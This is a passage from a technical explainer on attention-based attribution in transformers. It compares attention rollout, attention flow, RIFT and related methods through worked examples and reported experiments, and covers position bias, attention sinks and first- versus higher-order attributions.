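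One cannot compute a maximum flow by adding up the paths, because several paths may share a pipe. A standard algorithm sends as much as it can along one path and then looks for another with spare capacity, rerouting earlier flow where that helps, until no such path remains. This is much more expensive than multiplying matrices. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the cost of rollout as growing with d·n² and that of flow with d²·n⁴, its square. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, these expressions come to about 200,000 and 39 billion. (The rollout figure is for following one row, since multiplying out the full matrices takes longer.)

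Flow is still practical for short texts. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) computed the flows for one short sentence in GPT-2 in 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer. For larger inputs, they suggest skipping or merging layers, or treating neighbouring tokens as one, which loses some accuracy.

### Attention flows as Shapley values

Attention flow computes each token's maximum separately, so its scores need not sum to 1. In the example they sum to 1.5, although only 1 unit can leave token 3's output at a time. Tokens 1 and 2 cannot both receive 0.5 at once, because both depend on the single pipe from token 3 to token 2. This matters for a claim that attention flow has a firmer theoretical basis than other attention scores.

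Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which they could join. Their attractive properties include giving zero to a player who never changes the payoff and equal shares to two players who always add the same amount.

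In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They compute the maximum flow once for the whole network and credit each token with the flow that passes through it. Blocking a token removes only that token's flow, so each token adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens join. That amount is the token's Shapley value.

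Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 each add 0.5 to a group's maximum flow if the other is absent and nothing if it is present. If each group of input tokens is valued by its maximum flow, the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). These happen to equal the rollout scores here, but they differ from the attention flow scores.

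Computing the flow only once, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do, does not give well-defined scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a network can have many maximum flows. In the example, tokens 1 and 2 can share their 0.5 in any way, so (0.5, 0, 0.5) is as valid as (0, 0.5, 0.5). When they built the same network for real sentences in two equivalent ways, with the pipes running in opposite directions, they got different scores for every sentence they tried. They solve this by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution.

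Metzger and colleagues use a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values by definition, a correspondence they call trivial. Any list of scores can be made into Shapley values this way. Rollout scores are Shapley values if the payoff of a group is the sum of its members' rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that they cannot be. Calling scores Shapley values is therefore informative only if the payoff is something one wants to explain.

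All these versions use flow as the payoff instead of the model's output. A token that adds nothing to the flow is therefore guaranteed a score of zero, but one that adds nothing to the prediction may still get a nonzero score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff, which they say reflects the model's confidence and not whether it is correct. The link to confidence would itself need separate evidence, since the calculation uses attention weights and no class probabilities.

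Attention flow can be low for a token that changes a model's prediction. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji at the end lowered this to 10% and made "positive" the most likely class, at 59%. Yet the emoji's attention flow was low, and "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token. When Metzger and colleagues computed the flow for each head separately, some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, so averaging the heads had hidden the emoji's high flow in those heads.

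Shapley values of the model's own output would be more useful. Computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which takes more than a million runs for a 20-token text, so in practice people estimate them from a random sample of subsets.

### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods mainly on one grammatical task. They trained a transformer encoder with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key", not the nearer noun "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

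They measured importance with a removal test called blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They then compared these changes with the scores in the [CLS] row. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 test sentences for the scores computed at each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
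|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout (0.71) and flow (0.70) did far better than raw attention (0.29). This result was the argument for combining layers. But raw attention from the first layer alone reached 0.69. The tokens have not yet mixed in that layer, so a weight on a position is a weight on the word itself.

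The first column also shows that small choices can change the correlation a lot. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which moves [CLS] itself up the ranking and leaves the order of the words unchanged. This alone lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

The advantage was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema measured importance with gradients, with last-layer correlations of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The correlations also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.3.

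The correlations nearly disappeared on a more ordinary task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention scores with gradients on 100 examples, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained for this task. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the ranking of the three methods means little.

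Their remaining evidence is individual examples. In two sentences with a hidden pronoun, they checked whether BERT's attention was higher for the person whose gender matched the pronoun BERT predicted. Flow matched the prediction in both sentences, and rollout in only one. In a sentence that the verb model classified correctly, both methods gave high scores to the distracting noun, "systems", as well as to the subject, "article".

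Abnar and Zuidema presented rollout and flow as simple tools for visualisation and debugging that need only the attention weights. They urged caution in interpreting the scores because they rest on many simplifying assumptions. They noted that rollout was no more accurate than flow, although it treats the weights more strictly. They tested only encoders, and warned that in a decoder both methods would favour early tokens unless users corrected for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

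## Why summing over paths gives credit to irrelevant inputs

Rollout gives an input token credit for every path of attention weights that links it to the output. The credit is justified only if information travels along the path and still affects the result once all paths are added together. Attention weights do not show whether either condition holds.

### What each layer passes on

In the three-token example, token 2 attends to token 1 in layer 1, and token 3 attends to token 2 in layer 2. Rollout gives token 1 a quarter of the credit for token 3's output, although token 3 never attends to token 1. Adding value matrices to the example shows when this is a mistake.

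Token 1 starts with the vector (4, 0), token 2 with (3, 0) and token 3 with (5, 0). Layer 1's value matrix moves the first number into the second position, so token 2 receives (0, 4) from token 1. Token 2 adds this to its own vector and becomes (3, 4), where the 3 is its own content and the 4 comes from token 1. Token 3 attends to itself and becomes (5, 5).

Whether token 1 affects token 3 depends on layer 2's value matrix. If the matrix keeps only the first number, token 3 receives (3, 0) and ends up as (8, 5). This result would be the same whatever token 1 contained, so token 1 should get no credit. If the matrix keeps both numbers, token 3 receives (3, 4) and ends up as (8, 9). Setting token 1 to zero would now change the result to (8, 5), so token 1 does influence it and a score of zero would be wrong. The attention weights and rollout scores are the same in both cases.

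With W₁ and W₂ for the value matrices and x for the input vectors, token 3's final vector is

x₃ + W₁x₃ + W₂x₂ + W₂W₁x₁

These terms correspond to rollout's I, A₁, A₂ and A₂A₁, except that rollout leaves out the value matrices and weights each term by a quarter. In the first case, W₂W₁ is zero even though neither W₁ nor W₂ is zero, because layer 2 discards what layer 1 wrote.

This calculation holds the attention weights fixed. In a running model, token 1 could also change token 2's key and so affect how strongly token 3 attends to token 2. A removal test would detect that influence even if the value matrices blocked token 1's content. So when rollout links two tokens that no single layer links, the link may be an error or a real two-step influence, and the attention weights alone are not enough to tell which.

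Rollout also gives common words too much credit because it leaves out the value matrices in every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's value vectors are longer for rare words than for frequent ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT apparently limits the contribution of words like "the" mainly by giving them short vectors rather than low attention weights.

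### Paths that cancel

Even when every path carries information, two paths can cancel. Take four tokens with the values 4, 3, 1 and 5. In layer 1, tokens 2 and 3 both attend to token 1 and add its value to their own, which makes them 7 and 5. Tokens 1 and 4 attend to themselves, which doubles them to 8 and 10. Layer 2 has two heads. In the first, token 4 attends to token 2 and adds its value. In the second, token 4 attends to token 3 and subtracts its value. Token 4 ends up as 10 + 7 − 5 = 12, and the 4 that tokens 2 and 3 each took from token 1 cancels out.

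Token 1's value reaches token 4 by two routes, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two contributions cancel and token 1 has no effect on token 4's final value. The table compares the rollout scores for token 4 with the change in its final value when each input is set to zero.

| Input | Rollout score | Change in the result if set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
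| Token 2 | 0.125 | −3 |
| Token 3 | 0.125 | +1 |
| Token 4 | 0.5 | −10 |

Rollout gives token 1 twice the credit of token 2 or token 3, although token 1 is the only input without an effect. Attention weights have no sign, so rollout adds the two routes from token 1 even though their effects cancel.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf describe this in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* as relevance accumulating across layers where it should cancel out. They cite *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) for this problem, which reports that such simplistic assumptions often cause irrelevant tokens to be highlighted.

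### Multi-hop leakage in RhythmFormer

Chen and Nordling measured how much credit rollout gives to pairs that a layer had excluded. RhythmFormer, their model for estimating a pulse from video of the face, suits this measurement because some of its attention weights are exactly zero. In each of its six attention layers, a coarse stage compares regions of the video and keeps only the 40 best matches out of 640 candidates (320 in the last two layers). The layer then applies ordinary attention to the remaining regions.

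They used 141 clips of 160 frames from 12 people who were not in the model's training data. For each layer, they built a matrix of attention between the 64 squares of an 8 × 8 grid over the image, with zeros for the excluded pairs. Each matrix has 4,032 off-diagonal entries. About half of these were zero in the first layer, and the six layers together had 4,197 zeros on average.

Rollout turned all of these zeros into positive scores. The median score was 0.0106 for pairs that at least one layer had excluded and 0.0192 for pairs that no layer had excluded. If rollout spread its weight evenly over the grid, every score would be about 0.016. The excluded pairs held about 48% of all off-diagonal weight.

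The 48% overstates how much paths through other tokens restored. Chen and Nordling counted a pair as excluded if any single layer set it to zero, even if other layers attended to it directly. About 2,036 of the 4,197 zeros are in the first layer, and the other five layers share the remaining 2,160 or so. A pair that is zero in all six layers uses five of those remaining zeros, so at most about 430 of the 2,036 pairs can have been zero in every layer. The model attended to the rest directly in at least one later layer, which accounts for part of their rollout credit.

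Chen and Nordling computed skin coverage, the share of a heat map's total that falls on the face and neck. From the coarse stage to the final attention weights, median coverage rose from 0.35 to 0.59 for raw attention, but fell from 0.67 to 0.57 for rollout and from 0.64 to 0.46 for attention flow. They attribute rollout's fall to leakage, since its paths return credit to background areas that the selection had removed. They suspect that attention flow leaks in the same way but did not measure this. The two stages use grids of different sizes, which may account for some of the change.

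Skin coverage tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Only skin carries a pulse signal, but a model may still respond to something else, and Chen and Nordling mention another pulse model that sometimes reacted to red clothing. So they also ran a removal test. They divided each clip's pixels into eight groups by score, replaced one group at a time with the clip's average colour and measured how much the predicted pulse wave changed. Their faithfulness coefficient, SaCo, is 1 if a higher-scoring group always has the larger effect and −1 if it always has the smaller one. Pairs of groups with a larger difference in score get more weight.

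The median was 0.85 for both raw attention and rollout. By this measure, leakage did not make rollout less faithful than raw attention, whatever its effect on the look of the heat maps. Chen and Nordling infer that the model relies on the regions that rollout highlights, even where these extend beyond the skin. Alternatively, a test with only eight groups may be too coarse to detect credit spread thinly over many squares.

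### Beyond Intuition

Chen and Nordling's best results came from a method that Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Intuition*, had developed for text and image classifiers. It multiplies two sets of scores entry by entry:

T = P ⊙ F

P is a rollout that takes some account of the value vectors. It scales each token's column by

α_j = ‖z_j W‖ / ‖z_j‖

where z_j is the token's vector and W combines the value and output matrices. A token whose vector shrinks when it passes through W loses credit. F measures how strongly the model's loss responds to each attention weight in the last layer, averaged over 20 steps from a uniform video to the real one. Negative averages become zero, which removes credit from entries that the gradient does not support.

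Median skin coverage was 0.57 for ordinary rollout, 0.68 for P and 0.83 for the full product, and each step raised it in all 141 clips. The median SaCo score was 0.92. So on this model, Beyond Intuition produced more plausible maps and also did better on the removal test.

The result is weaker evidence that the method repairs leakage itself. P cannot return a restored link to zero, because it only multiplies positive numbers by positive numbers. Chen and Nordling do not report how much weight remains on the excluded pairs after the correction. Coverage could also have risen because background squares have shorter value vectors, whether their credit was direct or leaked.

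Scaling by length also does not remove either kind of false credit in the examples above. In the three-token example, token 2's vector after layer 1 is (3, 4), which has length 5. If layer 2 passes on only (3, 0), the length falls to 3, so the scaling multiplies the credit of both tokens 1 and 2 by 0.6, although layer 2 passed on all of token 2's own content and none of token 1's. In the example with cancelling paths, the values keep their full size, so the scaling changes nothing.

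Beyond Intuition was also less consistent between clips. Its lowest SaCo score was −0.53, on a clip in which the person rubbed an eye for six frames. Replacing those frames with neighbouring ones raised the score to 0.76, and the other three methods' scores recovered too. All this evidence comes from one model and 12 people filmed sitting still in good light. Chen and Nordling warn against extending it to other models with sparse attention.

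### Counting paths in a decoder

In a decoder, summing over paths gives early tokens more credit regardless of their content, because more paths lead from them to the answer. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculate the number of these paths in *RIFT*.

Let s be the position of an input token, t the position from which the model predicts the answer, and L the number of layers. In each layer, a path either stays where it is or moves to a later position, and it must arrive at t in the end. It therefore has to divide t − s forward steps among L layers. One can draw the steps as dots in a row and insert L − 1 dividers to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. Every arrangement of dots and dividers is a different path, so the number of paths is

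N(s, t) = binomial(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

With two layers, there are three paths from token 1 to token 3, since the first layer can move forward zero, one or two positions and the second layer covers the rest. With 28 layers, there are 28 paths to the answer position from the token just before it, because the one-position move can happen in any layer. From a token 100 positions back, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ paths.

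Jin and colleagues then ask what different scores would look like if every link had the same weight c, so that the tokens differed only in position.

| Score | Value for token s | For earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | cᴸ · N(s, t) | grows roughly like (t − s)ᴸ⁻¹ |
| Attention flow | c · (t − s + 1) | grows in proportion to distance |
| Best single path | c / L | stays the same |

The result for flow follows from the first layer, where t − s + 1 links lead from token s to positions that can still reach the answer. Each link can carry c, and with at least two layers, the paths from those positions to the answer need not share any links.

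Attention weights can't all be equal in a real decoder, because the first token has a single weight of 1 on itself, while the hundredth token has weights on a hundred tokens that must also sum to 1. Jin and colleagues call the assumption of equal weights a structural baseline and not a model of attention.

Rollout is still biased towards early tokens when the rows sum to 1. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, rollout gives the third token's credit as (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). After 28 layers, the first token has more than 99.9% of the credit, because credit can move only towards earlier tokens and stays at the first token once it gets there.

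Attention flow also favours early tokens for another reason. Flow from token s can enter the answer position t in the last layer only from positions s to t, so it cannot exceed the sum of the last layer's weights on those positions. If the last layer's weights, including the residual connection, are 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5 for four tokens, the limits are 1, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. Any positive weights would give limits that fall from left to right. In one of Jin and colleagues' models, the flow equalled this limit exactly, so its ranking of the tokens contained no information beyond their order.

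### RIFT: scoring only the best path

As an alternative, Jin and colleagues propose RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which scores each token by its best single path. It uses the same averaged matrices as rollout, with the same half share for the residual connection, but treats them as an electrical network. A link of weight c has resistance 1/c, a path's resistance is the sum over its links, and a token's score is

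RIFT(s) = 1 / (lowest resistance of any path from s to t)

A single weak link is enough to make a path poor, since a weight of 0.01 adds a resistance of 100.

A dynamic program finds the best paths for all tokens at once without listing them. It starts at the answer position after the last layer, where the remaining resistance is 0, and works down. For each token j below layer ℓ it computes

B_{ℓ−1}(j) = min over i ≥ j of [ 1/c_ℓ(i, j) + B_ℓ(i) ]

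so it tries every link out of j and adds the best result already found for the rest of the journey. In the three-token example, tokens 2 and 3 each need a resistance of 2 to get through layer 2, and token 1 cannot get through at all. One layer further down, token 1 can move to token 2 at a cost of 2, for a total of 4. Token 2 also has a total of 4, and token 3 has 1 + 2 = 3. The scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.33.

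RIFT therefore gives token 1 credit too, even if layer 2 passes on none of the token's content. It doesn't give a token extra credit for having many paths, but like rollout, it ignores value matrices and signs.

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on 576 prompts, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts were artificial lookup tasks. For example, a prompt might contain records such as "river: M" among filler text, and the model had to give the letter for "river". The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with one-word answers taken from the text.

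In each prompt, they chose 12 tokens, including those that led to the answer, and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. They recorded how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each score. They had expected a different electrical measure that adds up parallel paths to work, and found RIFT while exploring other prompts. They finalized the code and the success criterion before measuring any effects on the 576 new prompts.

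RIFT's average correlation with the replacement effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine sets of 64 prompts. Rollout's was 0.23 to 0.50 lower, and attention flow's was 0.44 to 0.65 lower. The results by task are below, along with those for a score that ranks tokens by how close they are to the answer position.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
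| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two conflicting values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

The effects of the two replacements for each token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so no score could have come close to 1. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts.

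Position explains much of the failure of attention flow and rollout. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout's correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.91 and −0.54, while the replacement effects were almost unrelated to position. The bias toward early tokens also grew with depth. When Jin and colleagues kept only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rollout favoured late tokens (0.59), but with all 28 layers it favoured early ones (−0.66).

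One alternative score multiplies the weights along a path, as rollout does, but uses only the best path. It was 0.01 to 0.10 behind RIFT, a much smaller gap than rollout's. Most of rollout's disadvantage on these prompts therefore comes from adding up the paths rather than from multiplying the weights. Another score, which takes the weakest link of the best path, came within 0.06 of RIFT on every set.

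In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best path made a single jump from the token that held the answer to the answer position and stayed on the residual connection in all other layers. Scoring each token by the highest attention weight it received from the answer position in any layer came within 0.03 to 0.20 of RIFT.

This simplicity may reflect the tasks, most of which ask the model to find one item and copy it. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong paths. Much of RIFT's correlation comes from separating the relevant record from everything else. Among the other tokens in the artificial prompts, whose effects were small and noisy, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token.

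### When rollout matches influence by position

Rollout's preference for early tokens partly reflects how language models behave, since they do respond more to some positions than to others. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) measured this in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. It used gradients to estimate how strongly the next-word prediction depends on each position in 256-token texts, averaged over many texts. The profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the middle.

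They then asked whether rollout reproduces these profiles, using a general version of the usual matrix:

Â = (1 − λ)I + λA

Ordinary rollout sets λ, the share of attention, to one half in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measured it from the size of the vectors:

λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

Here x stands for the vectors that enter the layer and a for what attention adds to them. If x has length 10 and a has length 1 at a right angle to it, λ is about 0.05. After 28 layers, the residual connections alone would keep more than a fifth of each token's credit in place with λ = 0.05, but less than a hundred-millionth with λ = 0.5.

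The table gives the average distance, as a share of the text's length, that credit would have to move to turn the rollout profile into the measured one. A distance of 0 means the profiles are identical. The blank-out column replaces gradients with a removal test that sets one input vector at a time to zero.

| Share of attention in rollout | Distance to gradients | Distance to blank-out |
|---|---|---|
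| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| One half | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gradient figures cover 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the blank-out figures cover the ten models on one dataset. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06, so the third version is nearly as close as one could expect. It was also the best in every comparison on texts of 2,048 tokens, although its advantage was small for some models, such as 0.14 against 0.15 for a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM.

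Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested whether the model of mixing predicts the effect of scaling the output of attention, which they multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. Their rollout predicted the direction in which influence would shift at the beginning and end of the text in all 24 comparisons. The measured shifts were generally smaller than predicted, probably because changing one layer also changes the attention in later ones.

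They also prove what happens as layers are added without limit, under some conditions on the size of the weights. If the sum of all the λ's is infinite, as it is for any fixed positive value, all the credit ends up on the first token. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some credit on itself. An earlier proof covered only attention without residual connections, and real models did not show the collapse it predicted. The new theorem does not settle which case applies to a real model, which has a finite number of layers.

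This success does not carry over to attributing individual outputs. For half of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the words' content from the attention scores, leaving only the model's fixed preference for nearby tokens. The resulting profile gives position 50 the same score whatever word is there. For the other half, they could not separate content from position this way, so they averaged contributions that include the value vectors over many texts. Both versions describe how influence depends on position in general, which is what the researchers set out to explain.

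These results therefore do not contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who compared particular words within a prompt. Their relevant records could be almost anywhere, so position did little to predict which replacement would matter. They also used ordinary rollout with its fixed half share, the version that did badly in both studies. Part of the disagreement may also come from how influence was measured. When they used gradients instead of replacements, rollout matched or beat RIFT on two of their seven artificial sets.

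### Attention sinks

Attention sinks add to the credit of early tokens. The sink in a decoder is usually the first token, and credit that reaches it stays there. Suppose all the other tokens put 80% of their attention on the first token in each of 12 layers. Rollout usually gives the residual connection half the weight, so each layer leaves 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 60% of the remaining credit on the other tokens. After 12 layers, they have only 0.6¹² ≈ 0.2% of the credit, and the first token has 99.8%.

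*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows this concentration in pictures of rollout for two texts in six models, including BERT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. A few unimportant tokens received most of the credit, and the pictures for the two texts were hard to tell apart. Two texts are not much evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the calculation.

Most of this credit is false because sinks usually have short value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, describes attending to such tokens as doing almost nothing, but rollout counts it as a large transfer of content.

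Attention to a sink need not transfer any content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on models trained with an extra learned key in each head. The matching value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to that key added nothing to the head's output. The large share of attention that normally goes to the first token went to the extra key instead, and the models predicted text about as well as before.

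Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that ordinary sinks do contribute a little when they shrank the first token's value vectors. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes measurements in which the sink's contribution was almost the same for every token that attended to it, so the head in effect adds a constant. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* interprets this constant as a learned subtraction.

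### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalising by the receptive field (the number of positions that can attend to each token) as a correction in decoders, but they gave no formula for it.

Metzger and colleagues propose that attention flow should satisfy a condition they call positional independence, which means that if all attention weights equal the same number c, every token's score should also be c. Jin and colleagues calculate that the flow in that case is c · (t − s + 1), so dividing by t − s + 1 would meet the condition. Metzger and colleagues instead print the divisor 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where m is the input token, n the token being predicted and O the number of tokens. The two m's cancel and leave 1 + O − n, which is the same for every input. Dividing by it changes the size of the scores but not their order, so it cannot remove a preference for early tokens.

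Dividing by t − s + 1 changes the order of the tokens but still does not identify which ones matter. In the four-token example, the last layer's weights were 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, and the largest possible flows were 1, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. Dividing these flows by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.25, 0.2, 0.275 and 0.5. Token 3 now ranks above token 1, although its weight is an eighth as large, because its score includes half of the large weight on token 4. Whenever flow reaches its limit, the corrected score is the average of the last layer's weights from that token onwards. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions of rollout and flow, so their results do not show how well a corrected version would predict the effect of replacing a token.

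## What is lost when pair scores become one score per input

Even if a corrected method scored every pair of tokens accurately, drawing a heat map with one score per token would still discard information, because it reduces an n × n matrix to n numbers.

### Four ways to reduce a matrix

Take an invented attention matrix for a [CLS] token and the words "not" and "good". Each row shows how one token divides its attention.

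| Reading token | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "not" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The four usual reductions turn this matrix into very different lists.

| Reduction | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] row | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Column sum | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Row sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row maximum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The [CLS] row puts "good" first, the column sum puts "not" first, and the row maximum puts [CLS] first.

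The [CLS] row leaves out every other row, and those rows matter in every layer of a classifier except the last. In this example, the [CLS] row omits the weight of 0.7 with which "good" attends to "not", the clearest sign that the model may have combined the two words.

The column sum, which Chen and Nordling used for RhythmFormer, does not show which tokens the attention came from. It gives equal weight to attention from [CLS] and attention from a position that the classifier never uses.

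The row sum is useless for attention and rollout matrices, because it is 1 for every token.

Schwenke and Atzmueller turn second-order scores, which have one number per pair of inputs, into first-order scores, which have one number per input, by taking the maximum of each row. The row maximum shows how concentrated a token's attention is, but not which token it attends to. For methods that have only first-order scores, they copy the list of scores n times to fill a matrix, which adds no information about pairs.

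Two attention matrices can describe very different behaviour and still have the same column sums. If each of two tokens attends only to itself, the matrix is the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each token splits its attention equally between the two, both rows are (0.5, 0.5). The column sums are (1, 1) in both cases, although the tokens exchange no information in the first case and receive identical mixtures in the second.

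This is unavoidable. Column sums, row sums and the choice of a single row are all linear maps, which means that each output is a fixed weighted sum of the matrix's entries. A linear map from n² numbers to n numbers sends at least n² − n independent directions to zero, so nobody can work backwards from the list to the matrix. It helps only a little that the rows of an attention matrix sum to 1. This leaves n(n − 1) free numbers, and fixing the column sums removes n − 1 more:

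n(n − 1) − (n − 1) = (n − 1)²

With two tokens, the attention matrix can change in only one direction without changing its column sums, the direction from the identity matrix to the uniform matrix. With 128 tokens, it can change in 16,129 independent directions. The row maximum is not linear, but the original row can't be recovered from it either, since (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same maximum.

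### Pair scores and interactions

Even a complete attention matrix does not show what two inputs jointly do to the output. That requires a measure of interaction. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. If the inputs in T are already present, the interaction between i and j is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call this measure of how two inputs interact the discrete derivative. It is positive if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller. An attention weight cannot be negative, so its sign cannot distinguish these two cases.

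Two inputs can interact even if neither attends to the other. Suppose [CLS] attends to two tokens, each of which adds 1 to the same number in [CLS]'s vector, and the feed-forward layer then computes max(0, sum − 1). The result is 0 with either token alone and 1 with both, so the interaction is 1 even though the attention weight between the two tokens is 0.

A large attention weight can also occur without any interaction between the two tokens. For example, an attention layer may add information from token 1, with a weight of 0.9, to token 2's vector. If the later layers only add up contributions with fixed weights, removing token 1 changes the output by the same amount whether or not token 2's own content is present.

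### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function shows what happens when a method represents an interaction with first-order scores. The function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both inputs are 1, and an absent input counts as 0.

| Inputs present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Whichever input joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each input therefore adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values, which average over the orders, are 0. A function that always returns 0 has the same Shapley values, even though its inputs never affect the output.

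The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, whereas for the constant function it is 0. The Shapley value of each input is its separate effect plus half of the interaction:

1 + ½ · (−2) = 0

Other first-order scores have the same problem with other functions. Removing either input of exclusive-or raises the output from 0 to 1, so a score based on single removals gives each input −1, which distinguishes exclusive-or from a constant. But the function −x₁ − x₂ also gets −1 for each input at the same point, and its inputs do not interact.

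*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the problem in a neural network that computes exclusive-or. The paper used Integrated Gradients, a first-order method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) received identical scores. Only a second-order method distinguished them, by finding a negative interaction at (1, 1).

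*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical admissions rule in which gender decides an applicant's outcome but gets a score that suggests it played no part. The rule computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits applicants whose result is above 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If g and d each average 0 when unknown, both Shapley values for the woman's result are 0.

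### Three inputs at once

Pair scores can fail in the same way when three inputs act together. Let each input be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the output be x₁x₂x₃. Suppose we want to explain the output at (1, 1, 1), which is 1. We treat absent inputs as unknown, so v(S) is the average output over the possible values of the inputs outside S. This average is 0 whenever any input is unknown, so no pair of inputs gives any information about the output by itself.

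The interaction between the first two inputs is 0 when the third is unknown and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when it is known. A single score for the pair has to combine these two numbers, and no way of combining them shows that the effect needs all three inputs.

One such index, the Shapley–Taylor index, gives each pair a third of the effect and each single input nothing. It gives the same scores to (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) / 3, where every pair does have its own effect. Third-order scores would distinguish the two functions, but they would have the same problem with a four-way product.

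### The marginalisation rule

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give a general rule for how second-order scores relate to first-order ones. They treat attribution as an operation that can be repeated. Let Aᵢ be the operation that takes a function f and returns input i's Integrated Gradients score. This score is itself a function of the inputs, so one can apply a second operation Aⱼ to find how much input j contributed to it. The result is the second-order attribution AᵢAⱼf, and adding up over one index returns the first-order attribution:

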